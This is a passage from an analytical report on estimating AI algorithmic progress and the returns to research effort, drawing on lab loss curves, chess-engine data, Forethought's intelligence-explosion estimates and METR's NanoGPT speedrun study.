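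Fixed hardware could also slow discovery. A method that helps only in large training runs looks unremarkable in small ones, and researchers without the compute for a large run may discard it. Small runs can also produce false positives. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and then failed at large scale.

### OpenAI's loss record

Laboratories know their own compute and recipes, so their records could resolve much of the uncertainty in estimates of algorithmic progress. OpenAI published a small part of its records on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki hoped that developers would adopt loss as a common measure for safety standards.

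*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up is 4- to 10-fold, according to 机器之心.

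This cannot be read as a sevenfold increase in algorithmic progress, because loss depends on effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, and OpenAI did not publish the physical compute. If each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by 0.05, for example, a drop of 0.1 means that effective compute grew 100-fold. That growth could come from 10 times as much physical compute and a 10-fold gain in efficiency, or from 100 times as much physical compute and no gain in efficiency. Outsiders also don't know how much each tenfold increase actually lowers the loss, because that depends on the test text and on how low the loss already is. Under the usual scaling laws, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in effective compute should produce a curve that flattens. OpenAI's curve steepened, which means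 that the growth of effective compute sped up, unless something is wrong with the measurements.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming together at once. If so, the company applied a backlog of ordinary research and used computing power that was already available. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for another large training run.

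If so, the sevenfold ratio compares a stall with the recovery from it, and an average over both periods is more informative. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or 0.057 a year, about 2.6 times the earlier rate. The catch-up account fits the dates well and requires no change in how fast researchers find improvements. If it is right, the rapid fall should end when the backlog runs out. It had not ended by November, when an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732.

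The measurements could also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a model that splits text into different tokens gets a different loss per token. The change might distort the flat early part of the curve, but it came too early to explain a break in 2026. The choice of test text is harder to dismiss, because a developer that trains on more code will predict code better even if its models don't improve as much at anything else.

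### Anthropic's curve and the gap between loss and capability

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve but argues against basing a limit on loss. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies use different data and units, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights.

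Anthropic's trend has a considerably different shape from OpenAI's. According to 机器之心's figures, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, which is 0.031 a year if the model dates from September, as 机器之心 has it, or 0.022 if one counts to its public release in November. Loss fell faster across three unreleased models, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, or 0.052 a year, but that rate rests on only three models in three months. Anthropic's progress therefore sped up about 1.5-fold at most in its released models, and about 2.5-fold in the unreleased ones. If a general advance in pretraining had caused OpenAI's break, one would expect a larger speed-up at Anthropic than this, so the comparison favours the catch-up account.

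Loss also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Anthropic scored both companies' models on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, raised the score by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Kaplan also warns that developers can shift the loss without affecting the finished model, for instance by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of training.

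The mismatch is in the opposite direction in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but its capability scores did not accelerate to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested a reason on 5 December. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more output tokens, so a score can move differently from the loss of the underlying base model. The note presenting this hypothesis received less review than METR's usual research.

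### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR also examined Anthropic's capability scores, including those of internal models, for an assessment published in November 2026. It found a break in the trend, after which the score rose by about 29 points a year. According to Anthropic's later figures, the score had risen by about 16 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the pace roughly doubled.

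The slope of Anthropic's capability trend doubled in late 2025. A popular explanation is that the company's researchers now have AI coding agents to help them. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and still receives new posts, suggests instead that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The slope of OpenAI's trend also doubled, but in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were too weak to have contributed much. Anthropic's trend did not change then, so each company sped up once, which is consistent with this explanation. Pretraining loss gives it some further support. Reinforcement learning raises capability without affecting that loss, and in Anthropic's released models the rate at which the loss fell rose by about half at most, while the slope of the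 capability trend doubled. This support is weak, however, because an equal drop in loss takes more effective compute when the loss is already lower.

The shape of the break is uncertain too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against that combination. A single larger model could have caused the jump, and the lasting acceleration left to attribute to AI assistance or other causes would then be smaller. METR could publish almost none of the underlying data, and the compute behind each model is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the faster pace came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

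## How much progress research effort buys

Estimating r, the returns to research effort, requires a good record of that effort, which few areas of software have. An analyst needs this record whether dividing growth rates or fitting the whole idea production function.

### Chess engines and other software

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has unusually good records of its progress and the research effort behind it. Its developers estimate each version's playing strength in Elo points, the rating scale of competitive chess, and they know how many points extra computing time adds. Erdil and colleagues used that relation to convert strength into efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling, which gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input as the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed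 changes.

The Stockfish estimate uses a version of the equation that allows for random variation and sudden jumps, because the chess engine's efficiency jumped in 2020 when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. This estimate of r is below 1, the threshold for acceleration, but the standard error is too large to rule out a value above 1.

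Dividing efficiency growth of 55 percent a year by growth in the number of tests of 23 percent a year gives an r of 2.4 for the same data. The two estimates differ because Stockfish was not on a steady growth path. If r is 0.825, research input that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent in the long run, which would suggest that developers were still using up the easy improvements. Causation might also run the other way. Developers may run more tests when the engine looks ready to improve, which could bias r in either direction.

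For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing in each field. A single growth rate is not enough data to fit the equation directly, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Before they added any data, the 90 percent interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5.

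| Field | Research input | Central r | 90% interval | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 (from the standard error) | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (training experience needed) | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
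| Linear programming (optimization under constraints) | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Fast progress doesn't imply a high r. Efficiency doubled every nine months in computer vision and every 6.3 years in linear programming, but the number of authors also grew much faster in computer vision, by nearly 90 percent a year compared with 7 or 8 percent. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of authors gives almost the same r for both fields.

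Some of these values rest on very little evidence. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues combined the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. In computer vision, the median λ is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That is hard to believe, since researchers duplicate each other's work, but a single growth rate can't separate λ from β.

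Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to its chess estimate because the chess data are best. But that estimate comes from Stockfish, a single program with a narrow goal, and computer vision is much closer to the AI research relevant here. The threshold of 1 also applies most directly to the efficiency of *running* AI systems, which determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The computer vision figure measures training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs.

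### Adjusting the estimates for AI research

Tom Davidson and his coauthors at Forethought, a research organisation, have tried to turn these figures into an estimate for AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson count software as having doubled when it increases the research AI systems can do by as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition includes improvements that make systems smarter as well as those that reduce the compute needed to run them. They thought that gains in capability might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that post-training and faster running might do the same. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the amount of hardware stays constant.

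Davidson and Houlden made the adjustments one at a time in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start with computer vision | 1.4 | Estimate by Erdil and colleagues |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Small experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, studies of human productivity 2.5; they chose 2 |
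| Post-training adds further gains | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | 1.7 | Ratio of two halving times for image classifiers, 9 and 16 months |
| Improvements get harder as software nears its limits | 1.2 | Assumes limits 10 orders of magnitude away and a steady decline in r |

The result is close to the starting value only because the upward and downward adjustments, each about threefold in total, nearly cancel. The same calculation gives 0.6 without the doubling for capability and 2.1 without the correction for fixed hardware scale.

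That correction is doubtful. Hernandez and Brown got the 16-month halving time by holding accuracy at AlexNet's level, while Erdil and Besiroglu got the 9-month one from a fit to many accuracy levels. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to the growing scale of hardware. But Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated progress at roughly AlexNet's level, and got 7.7 months. The gap may therefore reflect the choice of models and training settings more than hardware.

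Davidson and Houlden say that nobody should trust their exact numbers. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which puts the chance that r is above 1 at about 60 percent. The range is a reasonable way to express a guess, though its width is also a judgement.

### Counting researchers and compute

An estimate based directly on AI laboratories would avoid extrapolating from image classifiers, but the laboratories' research input is hard to measure. A count of papers on language processing misses work in other fields. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer, which came from computer vision. A count of a laboratory's staff misses the academic research that they read. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the leading laboratories, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise the estimate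 of r. Spending can overstate the growth of research input, because laboratories competing for scarce experts drive up pay, and twice the money then buys less than twice the research.

The estimate of r depends heavily on the choice of input. For example, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year (0.85 in natural logarithms) and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold (1.3). If compute efficiency rose threefold a year (1.1), then r with staff as the only input is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3.

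But researchers need compute for their experiments. A standard way to combine the two inputs is

research input = compute^s × labour^(1 − s)

If a company spends efficiently in a competitive market, s equals compute's share of the research budget. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59 percent. The share is about 75 percent after counting only research staff and including stock compensation and other research costs. If s is two thirds, research input grew by 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

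If AI systems replace the researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed, only labour grows. Each doubling of labour then raises research input by a third of a doubling, so the return to labour is 0.96/3, or about 0.32, far below the threshold.

The result also depends on the disputed rate of progress. A tenfold yearly gain instead of a threefold one raises every version of r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 times:

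| What grows | r at threefold progress | r at tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, with compute ignored | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Staff and compute together | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| Labour only, with compute fixed | 0.32 | 0.67 |

If compute's share is two thirds, the return to labour stays below 1 even at the tenfold rate, and only a yearly gain of more than 30-fold would lift it above 1. Davidson and Houlden assume a share of one half, which gives a return of 1.07 at the tenfold rate. All these figures also assume steady growth, which is hard to confirm with three years of data from one company.

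Better algorithms could get around the shortage of compute because, as Eth and Davidson point out, they also reduce the compute that experiments need. If developers learn to train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments of that size. Fixed hardware would then support more and more experiments, and the relevant value would move back towards 0.96 or 2.0. This works only if experiments of a fixed size remain informative as the best models improve.

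### Whether labour can replace compute

The formula above also assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily labour can replace compute, is exactly 1. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for instance by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress. With compute fixed, progress could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find, and the usual threshold for r would no longer apply.

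Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research staff and compute from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with compute will shift heavily towards compute. The elasticity is the percentage rise in compute per employee when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute.

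Using 27 yearly observations, they got 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that labour and compute are good substitutes.

Larger models may require larger experiments, so they then redefined the compute input as the number of frontier-size training runs a company's research compute could support. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier experiments.

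Both answers come from the same trend, a fall in labour's share of research spending. The price of an arithmetic operation fell while companies spent a larger share of their research money on compute, as one would expect if compute was replacing labour. But frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as they became more expensive relative to labour, presumably because labour couldn't replace them.

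The data don't show which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute, 1 to 3 in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments that a company could run constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, so the very close fit is not evidence for the estimate. The first estimate has better data, but controlling for the size of training runs changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages are guesses. Even with wider standard errors that allow for such problems, 0.66 and 0.42, the two estimates remain on opposite sides of 1.

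Even with an elasticity below 1, software progress could speed up a lot before compute limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that at an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times faster. With equal weights on the two inputs, an elasticity of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2, and an elasticity of zero would allow no speed-up. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough, though this result comes from a model, not a new measurement.

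### The NanoGPT speedrun

The estimates so far rely on effort inferred from tests, papers or payrolls. METR instead tried to count the hours behind individual improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest from which Gundlach derived a yearly gain of about 1.6-fold. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text as quickly as possible. The contest began with a copy of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). According to METR (2026), 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Part of that gain came from faster low-level code, which lets the chips do more operations per second but doesn't reduce the number needed.

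In July 2026, METR published an estimate of the human effort involved. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which took them 142 hours and produced a total speedup of 9.8 percent. It also asked a language model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and related discussion. The model's estimates for the six records were too low, so METR multiplied every estimate by 1.58. The total came to about 1,650 hours by April 2026, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

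Early records cost about $200 for each 1 percent of speedup, because contestants mostly imported known techniques. From record 19, in January 2025, each 1 percent took around 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. That cost stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If speed doubles and the cost of a further 1 percent doesn't rise, 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. That would mean ideas are not getting harder to find, and constant effort would produce steady exponential progress.

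The estimates of hours are too uncertain to support so strong a conclusion. If β were 0.48, as in chess, the hours needed for a 1 percent speedup would rise by only about 40 percent over a doubling of speed, which this method could easily miss. The language model's estimates agreed poorly with the contributors' own. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model estimated about 7. Contributors spend most of their time on ideas that fail, and little of that work shows in the finished code, so the method could also miss a rise in the number of failures. One of the two contributors also reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, which the estimates for single records leave out. Both said that good ideas were becoming scarcer while their own tools and intuition improved. The hours needed per speedup may have stayed flat because these two trends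 offset each other.

The estimate of r also depends on whether imported ideas count as input. Contestants had put in about $50,000 of effort by record 19 and five times that by April 2026. Cumulative input thus doubled 2.3 times while speed doubled 1.2 times, which makes r about 0.5, whereas a β of zero implies that r has no upper limit. The low figure depends on counting effort only from May 2024. If the count included the years of published research that contestants drew on, cumulative input would hardly have grown since record 19, and r would be far higher.

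METR itself doubts that the cost would stay flat across more than one doubling. Compute also matters much less in the contest than at a laboratory because the contest's scale is so small. A full run takes under two minutes, and the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. Some ideas carry over to large models. Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But many small tricks probably won't transfer, and a laboratory has to pay for larger experiments to find out which ones do.

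METR also gave AI agents built on six models up to $10,000 each to improve on record 78. The best two, built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved speedups of about 1.5 and 1 percent respectively after METR rechecked their results. At the usual rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a speedup of about 4 percent, though that rate leaves out the cost of chips. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR's setup kept 32 chips available throughout. The agents matched people only on budgets up to about $3,300, though newer models may do better. The value of each dollar of research fell as the agents spent more, so a dollar spent on them did not represent a fixed amount of research input.
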